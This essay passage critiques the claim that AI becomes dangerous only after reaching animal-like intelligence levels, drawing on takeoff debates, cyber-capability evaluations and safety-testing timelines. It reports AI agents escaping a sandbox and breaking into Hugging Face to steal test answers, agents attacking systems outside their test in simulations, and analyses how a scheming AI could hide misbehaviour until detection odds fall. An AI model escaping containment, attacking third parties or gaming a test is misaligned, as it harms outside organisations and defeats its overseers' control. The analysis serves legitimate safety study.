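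An overall score can even stay flat while one ability improves sharply. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the general index of Artificial Analysis, another evaluation company, but made significant gains on the company's index for programming agents. Anyone watching only the general index would have seen little reason to repeat their safety tests.

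Epoch AI's general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the group had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. Some models have a cyber score but no general score, because they have been tested on too few of the other benchmarks. The separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity can show that a model is unusually strong in one area for its general level. But Epoch AI adjusts them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show which area is advancing fastest over the long run.

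## Is there time to test between levels, and do the results carry over?

Even if AI did pass through levels in a fixed order, people would need enough time to test each level, and the results would have to hold at the next. Some of the people who most fear AI describe almost the same levels as LeCun, but they conclude that there will be very little time between the highest ones.

### A short human range

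Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could end humanity, wrote in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He preferred a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and much empty space to the right. He placed the idiot and Einstein almost side by side because they have the same brain parts and perhaps a few small genetic differences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar line in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and warned that an AI might seem to leap from stupid to brilliant only because people judge it by the narrow range of human intelligence.

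If this picture is right, the time between levels is shortest where testing matters most. Developers might have years to study a machine at the level of a mouse, but only weeks between one that matches a weak human and one that outperforms every human.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Neither had a unit of distance that could settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky was measuring differences in brain design, and his evidence was that the idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Commenters on Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried the essay, pointed out that mice have these parts too. By that measure, the whole line from mouse to Einstein is short. One commenter also rejected the idea that intelligence is a single number.

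That last objection is the most serious, because Yudkowsky's line depends on a single scale even more than LeCun's ladder does. It requires distances as well as an order. The animal research supports a rough order among related primates but provides no distances.

Without the scale, "the human range" has no length, but researchers can still time how long AI takes to go from the level of a human beginner to that of a human expert on any one task, such as playing Go or breaking into a computer network. This may take decades for one task and months for another. For safety, the tasks that could do severe harm matter most.

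### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky has another reason to expect little time for testing, which depends less on AI passing through animal-like levels in order. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have built nuclear power stations. If a small biological change had such large effects, a small improvement to an AI system might too.

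Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered this in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for the kind of usefulness a technology has. Traits under selection improve gradually, while other traits can change very fast. Developers work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. He expected the world economy to double over a complete four-year period before the first year in which it doubled. Doubling in four years would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, which people would notice.

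Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had only found a difference between evolution and engineering, then assumed that it would make progress smooth. He thought the important fact was that a fairly small number of added genes turned something like a chimpanzee into an animal that could master chemistry and metallurgy, which none of its ancestors had needed. So designs exist in which one modest change brings many new abilities at once. His example was that no other primate can drive a car with even ten times the accident rate of a human driver.

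He allowed that the dangerous system could have predecessors, but argued that a predecessor can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. He also conceded that the training methods behind language models follow Christiano's gradual path somewhat more closely than evolution did.

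Christiano's distinction between what a process aims at and what it does not is good, but it is less reassuring about safety than about the economy. By his reasoning, abilities that developers are not working on can change quickly. If a company trains a model to write better software and the model becomes much better at attacking software as a result, the danger could rise suddenly even while the company makes smooth progress on its own goal.

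Others have questioned whether the comparison with chimpanzees shows anything. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that human abilities took off because people learn far faster than evolution does and began to pass on what they had learned. He sees no similar bottleneck to remove in AI training. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply and shifted only slightly toward expecting a very fast rise. The human takeoff is a single event with several plausible explanations, so it can't justify much more than a slight shift.

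Ngo also observed that Christiano's gradual version is much faster than any mainstream view. This matters more for the ladder argument than who won, because progress can be smooth and still leave no time for testing. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and at most another year to become far better than people. Under a forecast like that, there would be no sudden jump, but anyone testing at every step would have to work very quickly.

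### Crossing the human range on one task

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, has measured how long machines took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. Three of its results differ widely:

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 years |
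| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The two games are evidence against a general rule that AI passes quickly through the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* found that machines reached beginner level only about four years after the first attempt, and that passing through the human range took by far the longest. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found the reverse for classifying photographs, where programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

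The long averages can hide rapid progress near the end. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives the figure of thirty years for Go, but for most of that time no program could seriously challenge a professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat the European champion in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a system that broke the trend with little new technology. The starting dates are also uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some tasks, researchers tested programs only against experts, so there may be no record of when a program passed a beginner.

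Yudkowsky could fairly reply that draughts programs had no general intelligence and that his claim was never about board games, but then the games don't support him either. Hacking is a more useful example, because it can do harm and has been tested on the kind of AI that people now build. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. In its main short tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete the beginner exercises, and that no model completed an expert one before April 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert exercises 73 percent of the time. On this task, AI crossed most of the human range in about two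 years.

### Eight months in 2026

Recent intervals have been shorter still. Frontier models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, when it appeared in March 2026. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, a result verified by ARC Prize and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, somewhat below Claude Fable 5.2.

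Part of the difference between 70.3 and 100 percent therefore comes from a contextual variable, like the number of pecks in the pigeon experiments. Developers also knew about the benchmark for those eight months and could work toward it. But even by the lower score, models went from almost complete failure to success on most of the test within a year. Anyone who had chosen "works out the rules of an unfamiliar environment" as a milestone would have had eight months to study the models in between.

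The AI Security Institute's simulated company networks are closer to a real danger. The model gets a goal and has to carry out a whole attack without human help, in place of one isolated exercise. Three of these networks fell between April and November:

| Network | First model to finish it | Successful attempts | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
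| Cooling Tower | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 | December |

The Last Ones requires 32 steps, from first looking around the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network was small and weakly defended. The model started with access to it, nobody tried to stop the attack, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

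Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder than the AI Security Institute's earlier networks, where staff had planted a weak route for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that staff planted none this time and added stronger security controls. Experts also reviewed the network's design for weaknesses, according to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models got in on every run that finished. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its networks before.

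The conditions still favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automatic defences but no security team, and that a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. However, they had no internet access, and a small network without cloud systems or real users offers fewer ways in.

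The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but it doesn't reliably show whether they could escape notice in a real company. Progress looks less complete in tests on real products. Irregular, an AI security company, gave GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, including the discovery of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

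The most telling result for the spacing premise is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed on Zero Energy every time. It might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, but under the same conditions its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never failed a completed run. Safety testers therefore had no model in OpenAI's main line that broke into such networks only occasionally for them to study.

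The AI Security Institute also estimated in February 2026 that models' time horizons for hacking, measured at an 80 percent success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate of the doubling time had been eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the institute, reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Getting from there to eight-hour tasks takes a thirtyfold increase, or nearly five doublings, which would take about 23 months at 4.7 months each. But by May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

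Six tasks is a very small sample, and experts had estimated the length of many tasks without timing anyone doing them. Even so, AI advanced more than a year ahead of the forecast, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The institute did not know whether the new models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

These intervals come from existing systems, which took between two months and a year to go from failing a serious test to passing it every time. None of them measures the time between two of LeCun's animal levels. Nobody has built his cat-level machine, so nobody can say how long its developers will have before the dog-level one.

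### How long safety work takes

Testers can run an existing test quickly. The AI Security Institute examined GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The typical successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and four days were enough for a dozen attempts. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

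Four days of testing can show that a model can do something, but are much less likely to reveal a fault that appears once in ten thousand conversations or only in a situation nobody thought to set up.

Designing a new test is far slower. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The two models solved it the first time the institute used it, so the institute knows they can do at least this much, but not how much more. To test at each level, the next test has to be ready before models reach that level. In this case, building the test took about as long as models took to reach the level.

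The 4.7-month doubling time gives a rough idea of what different amounts of waiting are worth. After *t* months, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete grows by a factor of

2^(*t* / 4.7)

It grows by about 7 percent in 14 days and about 23 percent in six weeks, and it more than doubles in the five months that Zero Energy took to build. Actual progress comes in uneven jumps as companies finish new models. These figures are probably too low, because the models of spring 2026 exceeded the trend.

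Developers can choose to lengthen the intervals, as Anthropic did in late 2026. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies now had to slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

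The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put both measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company will presumably start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

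The shorter wait has the larger effect if a company keeps to it with every new model, since each model then starts helping with the next one later than it otherwise would:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

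Amodei proposed the longer wait as a possible legal requirement. The estimates assume that companies apply the waits consistently, and the 60-to-90-day figures also assume that the waits start in January 2027 and cover even small model improvements. Lifland calls the uncertainty high. He and his colleagues also strongly believe that making superhuman AI safe would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

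The estimate of two to three days measures how much later the danger arrives, which is what the spacing premise is about. Anthropic's staff also have six more weeks to secure and align this particular model, which may help a great deal. The delay can differ from the amount of safety work gained because a company can improve its safeguards and its research at the same time.

A company acting alone can't delay a release much longer than a few weeks without falling behind its competitors. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The time between levels depends at least partly on how fast companies choose to go, though LeCun treats it as a fact about how technology develops. Laws or agreements could therefore give developers more time to test than they have now. At the end of 2026, with voluntary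 delays of a few weeks, developers do not have enough time between one frontier model and the next to build new tests, find the faults and correct them.

### The turbojet comparison

Time to test is useful only if the results still apply to the next system. LeCun expects that they will, mainly because of the history of other machines. In June 2023 he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had built one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable by running them, seeing what broke and changing the design.

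This is a sensible description of how most technology became safe, and a reasonable warning against working out safety rules for machines whose design is unknown. Someone who tried to prevent engine failures in 1930 might have spent years on the wrong materials.

The history of early jet travel shows the conditions under which the method works. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Each flight had stretched the metal of the cabin slightly, and after roughly a thousand flights it cracked. Earlier tests had missed this. Airlines grounded the aircraft, and investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pressurised the cabin repeatedly until it split. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1958.

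Trial and correction succeeded here even though the fault had stayed hidden through testing and two years of flights. But the accidents left everyone else free to investigate. The cause stayed the same while investigators looked for it, and being observed did not change how a Comet flew. The manufacturer also had more than four years to fix the problem, and airlines could use other aircraft in the meantime.

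Some faults in AI, like metal fatigue, can be corrected after they first appear. If people get a model to help with a cyberattack, the developer can study the case, strengthen the filters and watch for similar attempts. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier security work and extra checks on anyone who wanted broader access. This is correction from one model to the next, much as LeCun describes. It works only if the first serious misuse is small enough to recover from, which becomes less certain as models get better at breaking into networks.

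### Faults that weaker systems don't show

Other faults may not appear until a system is capable enough to cause serious harm. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants something its operators would forbid and can hide what it does. He accepts that an AI able to hide 95 percent of what its actions mean will come before one that can hide them completely. But he argues that the earlier AI will do nothing wrong, because it would expect to be caught.

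A little arithmetic shows why its restraint would tell the operators so little. Suppose a forbidden action would bring the system a gain *G* if nobody noticed and a loss *L* if somebody did, and that *p* is its chance of going unnoticed. It does better by acting only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose an AI would lose 99 times as much by being caught misbehaving as it would gain by succeeding. It would then misbehave only if its chance of going unnoticed were above 99 percent. Systems with a 50, 90 or 98 percent chance would all behave perfectly, but one with a 99.5 percent chance would not. Behaviour would therefore change suddenly even if the ability to hide rose smoothly, and even very thorough tests of how the first three systems behave would not distinguish them from systems with no wish to misbehave. Yudkowsky expects that operators would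 congratulate themselves on seeing an AI avoid actions they dislike.

The example assumes that the system has a goal its makers did not intend and that it is good at judging its own chances. LeCun rejects the first assumption. He thinks machines won't want to dominate anyone unless somebody builds them to. Testers can also set up a situation in which the system seems certain to get away with misbehaving and see what it does, although a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap.

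The models of 2026 have also been less careful. In several incidents that year, AI agents told only to complete a cybersecurity test attacked real systems outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) followed up on these incidents by testing Astra before its release. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target relies on, such as shared software. The institute used language models to simulate the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did could affect a real computer.

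Visible misbehaviour like this is what Schneier and Brooks hoped for, because it gives developers a mild case to learn from. But some of it happened during safety tests, so testing at each level may become dangerous as the systems improve. The incidents had also not yet led to better behaviour in the simulations, where GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have trained most of GPT-6 Astra before it could make use of the incidents, and the institute had turned off the filters that should block such attacks in practice. Even so, anyone who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's test results to predict that its successor would be no worse would have been wrong.

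A test result may not apply to a newer version of a model, even if the name stays the same. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that the institute tested in April could not finish Cooling Tower, but a newer version finished it within weeks. The institute warned that such jumps in ability do not always come with a new release.

The best evidence on whether results carry over comes from a review by METR, the research group that estimates time horizons. Anthropic had stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the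 company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not sure that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The models had not caused a catastrophe and probably couldn't have, so mistakes at this level were still survivable, which an advocate of the ladder argument could find encouraging. But people were safe because the models were weak, and each new model is stronger. A good record at that level therefore reveals very little about whether safeguards would hold against a more capable model. METR also published its review about three months after the date it covered. At the institute's 4.7-month doubling time, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete would have grown by more than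 half in between.

Safety lessons would carry over more convincingly if a safeguard had held against a model clearly strong enough to do serious damage without it. Two models in the Zero Energy tests were that strong, at least against networks like the one tested. But the institute had switched the safeguards off, so the tests could not show whether they would have held.

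## Would an animal-level milestone warn of danger?

If a company announced a machine as smart as a cat, the news would be useful according to the ladder argument, because dangerous systems would be closer but not yet here. People more often use the same reasoning to conclude that there is little to worry about yet, because no machine has reached cat level. Both uses depend on the premise that AI becomes dangerous only at the higher levels.

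A milestone has to meet four conditions to work as a warning signal. People must agree on a test, or they won't know when a machine has reached the milestone. The milestone must come before the danger. The lead time between the two must be long enough for people to respond. And the signal can't give too many false alarms, or people will start to ignore it. A cat-level milestone has no agreed test. It also failed to come before one danger. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's systems, when LeCun thought no machine was close to cat level.

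### What would count as cat level?

LeCun has not proposed a test for cat-level AI, or said how much of a cat's memory, planning and physical understanding a machine would need. The obvious approach is to compare cats' and machines' scores on the same tasks, but cats can score poorly. In Fink's maze, ten cats did worse than painted turtles, so a machine that gradually improved at the maze would reach cat level before turtle level.

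Contextual variables would make tests underrate some machines and overrate others. If a robot keeps bumping into a sheet of glass while trying to fetch an object behind it, it may not understand transparent barriers, or its depth camera may not detect glass. Its makers would have to repeat the test with another sensor to find out. A robot can also pass for the wrong reason. If it has practised on thousands of simulated glass sheets, it may have learned only that task, just as the pigeons could have memorised every display. False passes are a bigger problem with machines than with animals, because a developer can train a machine on a published test.

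A proper test would therefore need tasks chosen in advance, scores from real cats on those tasks, unfamiliar rooms and objects, and several versions of each task with different sensors and rewards. It would also need a rule for mixed results, such as a robot that beats cats at nine tasks but fails the tenth. The company that built the robot would have a commercial reason to call it cat-level, while sceptics could cite the failed task as evidence that it isn't.

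Something like this has already happened one level down. Claude Opus 4.7 reached rat level as measured by Bugaud's text mazes, but people had not agreed on that test beforehand, so anyone could object that a maze made of text characters is not much like a physical one.

### What the absence of cat-level AI tells us

Suppose people agree on a test and no machine passes it. How reassuring this is depends on how closely the danger is linked to a cat's abilities. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters.

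Take a dangerous capability that you think is as likely as not to exist already, so you start at 50 percent. If it doesn't exist, suppose there is a 95 percent chance that you will see no cat-level AI. Let *a* be the chance that you will see no cat-level AI if the capability does exist. When you look around and find no cat-level AI, the probability that the capability exists becomes

0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5 × 0.95) = *a* / (*a* + 0.95)

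If the capability nearly always comes after cat level, *a* is small, say 5 percent. The probability then falls from 50 to 5 percent. If the two are nearly unrelated, *a* might be 80 percent, and the probability falls only to 46 percent. The same formula, with the chances of seeing a cat-level machine in place of the chances of not seeing one, gives the last column:

| Link between the capability and cat level | *a* | Probability after seeing no cat-level AI | Probability after seeing one |
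|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always comes after cat level | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Nearly unrelated | 80% | 46% | 80% |

You have seen no cat-level AI in either row. The top row is reassuring only on the assumption that danger comes late, and someone reassured by the absence of cat-level AI can't also use that absence as evidence for the assumption.

As the last column shows, the arrival of a cat-level machine would be a reason for more concern even in the bottom row, because in this example such machines are rare when the capability doesn't exist. But one would appear in only a fifth of the cases in which the capability does exist, so its absence would provide almost no reassurance.

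Which row is closer to the truth depends on the danger. An AI system that could keep factories and power stations running without people would need robots that cope with unfamiliar places, so the lack of cat-level robots is a good reason to think that nobody has such a system. It isn't a reason to think that nobody has an AI system that could attack a computer network, because such an attack doesn't need a body.

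### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the test ran in an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure the most they could do. The models escaped onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its systems and took the answers.

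OpenAI found no sign that the models were pursuing any other goal. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that their agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, but did not know whose model was responsible when it first made the break-in public. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which carried out most of the break-in and which OpenAI never intended to release.

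LeCun ranks the systems that did this below a cat, so at least one dangerous capability arrived before cat level.

LeCun blames the people who ran the test. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes (isolated test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* that LeCun, in Seoul in October, again rejected fears of uncontrollable AI and said that better safeguards could contain the risk.

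Much of this is right, and a more careful company would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concluded in its own technical report on the incident that the guardrails around its public products would have flagged what the agents were doing. There had also been earlier signs. In May, agents in the test environment had started communicating with one another in ways nobody expected, and in early July they caused an outage.

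The claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is harder to accept. OpenAI asked them to solve cybersecurity problems, and it describes what they did as unintended. A student who is told to pass an exam and breaks into the examiner's office has not followed instructions. The technical report draws lessons for alignment as well as security, including that models often find unintended ways to score well and that their persistence can make this worse. The sandbox's designers could not have fixed the flaw that let the models out, because nobody had known about it, but they could have put more barriers behind it.

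The larger problem with LeCun's reply is that it is about who was at fault for the break-in, while the ladder argument depends on when AI becomes dangerous. A machine that can't do serious damage doesn't need a well-designed sandbox. If companies need much better sandboxes now, their systems are already dangerous, well below the level at which he expects danger. LeCun came close to accepting this in Seoul, where he said that today's AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, but made an exception for mathematics and software development, as 박 reported. Attacking a computer network depends largely on understanding software, so the exception covers this danger.

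He could still say that trial and correction worked, since the damage seems to have been limited, OpenAI shut the prototype down, and both companies have strengthened their defences. This is a reasonable defence of learning from accidents, but people learned from a mild case of the danger itself, and animal levels played no part. The milder incidents in May and early July were also warnings of this kind, and they did not prevent the serious one.

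### Why an agreed alarm may never come

If cats are the wrong milestone, people won't agree on a better one, according to Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone did something about the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

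Yudkowsky thinks people in a group stay put mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. Each glances at the others, who are also trying to look calm. Seeing smoke under a door is a better reason to believe in a fire than hearing an alarm. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many signs of danger but no clear alarm. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He argues that this will keep happening because the impressive tasks machines manage first will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. A cat-level test would probably have the same problem, since the first machine to pass may well do so because the test turned out to have a shortcut.

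Experts can't be relied on to see the danger coming either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them, and another named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50 to 60 percent, and within months someone had reached about 70.

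The dishes example has lasted better, since LeCun was still talking about dishwashers in 2024. But neither answer would have been much use as a warning, because nobody had said what we could conclude about danger if a robot could empty a dishwasher.

Yudkowsky's prediction has held up well so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks people once proposed as alarms. AI can now do all of them, but none led people to agree that human-level AI was close. The page distinguishes such alarms from a "warning shot", such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in was close to that example, and it did not produce agreement either. Forlini reports that, of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are deeply concerned about AI's risks and LeCun is not.

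But Yudkowsky set a high standard by asking for a sign of human-level AI that everyone would accept. A safety rule only needs agreement from the people who run a company or a regulator, and they can deal with one danger at a time. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that people leave a building when the fire alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, even a fairly arbitrary signal might work if people have decided in advance how to respond.

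### Canaries

Miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. The method worked because the same gas harmed both. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) look for AI milestones that are similarly connected to later developments.

Earlier lists of canaries, or warning milestones, mostly lacked an explanation of what each milestone would make possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three: AI that can formulate its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Conversation systems of this kind were in wide use within three years. The summary doesn't explain what the milestones were supposed to lead to, so readers couldn't tell from it what to prepare for.

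In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, researchers first choose an event to worry about and ask experts what current AI would have to overcome before it could happen. The experts then draw a graph with an arrow from each milestone to any others it would help bring about. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottleneck that all later milestones depend on.

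To illustrate the method, they interviewed 25 experts about what was keeping AI from performing like an average adult on economically relevant tasks. They then drew the arrows themselves and found three candidates. The first is the ability to break what a system perceives into parts that it can recombine, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and new concepts. The second is flexible memory, and the third is the ability to use concepts for things that can't be seen, such as numbers or other people's intentions.

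A milestone chosen as a precursor to a specific danger is a better warning than an animal level, because someone has to state why it should come before the danger, and others can check the reasoning. A cat-level machine would have many abilities, and most of them would not lead to a network attack.

The arrows in Cremer and Whittlestone's graph are still guesses, and they call the graph far from definitive. A milestone such as flexible memory can also come too late to warn of a particular danger. GPT-5 did very badly at storing new long-term memories in 2025, and less than a year later other language models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. Anyone who had waited for better memory before preparing for such attacks might have waited too long. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed memory as a sign of general human-level ability, not of hacking. Each danger needs its own graph, and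 making each one may take a full research project.

They also acknowledge that the method assumes some delay between one milestone and the next, and that reaching a canary could instead lead to very rapid progress. They suggest counting a milestone as a canary even on fairly weak grounds, because they would rather have some false alarms than miss a real danger. They also warn that a good map of what AI still lacks could help developers build it sooner.

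### Testing for the danger itself

The most direct warning comes from testing for the dangerous capability itself. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules that set which protections a model must have based on its results in such tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025, set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reached High had to have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deployed it, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development.

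These tests require no theory about the order in which abilities appear. They are the best available signal of known dangers, though they have several weaknesses.

A test for a dangerous capability gives no lead time if the model has to be dangerous to trigger it. The threshold has to be lower than the level that people fear, and the doubling times from the AI Security Institute show roughly how much lower. Suppose, purely for illustration, that models become dangerous when they can complete hacking tasks that take a person eight hours, and that developers want a year's notice. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows in a year by a factor of

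2^(12 / 4.7) ≈ 5.9

The alarm should therefore go off at 8 / 5.9 ≈ 1.4 hours. But models went from 16-minute tasks to tasks of at least eight hours in about eight months, with task length doubling about every 1.6 months. At that speed, the alarm would have given developers about four months' notice instead of twelve. They could set the threshold even lower, but then many models that turn out to be harmless would also trigger it.

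As with the pigeons, a low score may only mean that the testers used the wrong setup or stopped too early. Tests also cover only the dangers that people have thought of.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during this kind of test, so a test meant to protect people caused harm. Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, which leaves only the sandbox to contain it. The prototype was also never going to be released, so a rule that applies only before release would not have covered it. OpenAI says it now needs stronger protections and monitoring during internal testing.

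A capability test also doesn't measure whether a model will attack someone without being asked. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, the models attacked another company to get the answers. The test wasn't designed to find out whether they would do this. Companies need separate tests for that tendency.

Finally, the developer usually writes the framework, runs the tests and decides what happens next. OpenAI said it would take the results of its review to its own safety committees. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, to assess how the models had behaved and publish their findings. Outside checks make the results more credible, especially if the developer can't choose when they happen.

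### Where animal tests are still useful

Animal tests make much more sense for robots than for language models, which are dangerous because of what they can do. A robot may be dangerous because it lacks an ability, such as object permanence. A delivery vehicle that loses track of a cyclist behind a parked van may turn into her path, and a household robot that forgets the toddler behind the sofa may back over him. A test based on animal research would work as a minimum requirement for these robots, and failing it would be the warning of danger.

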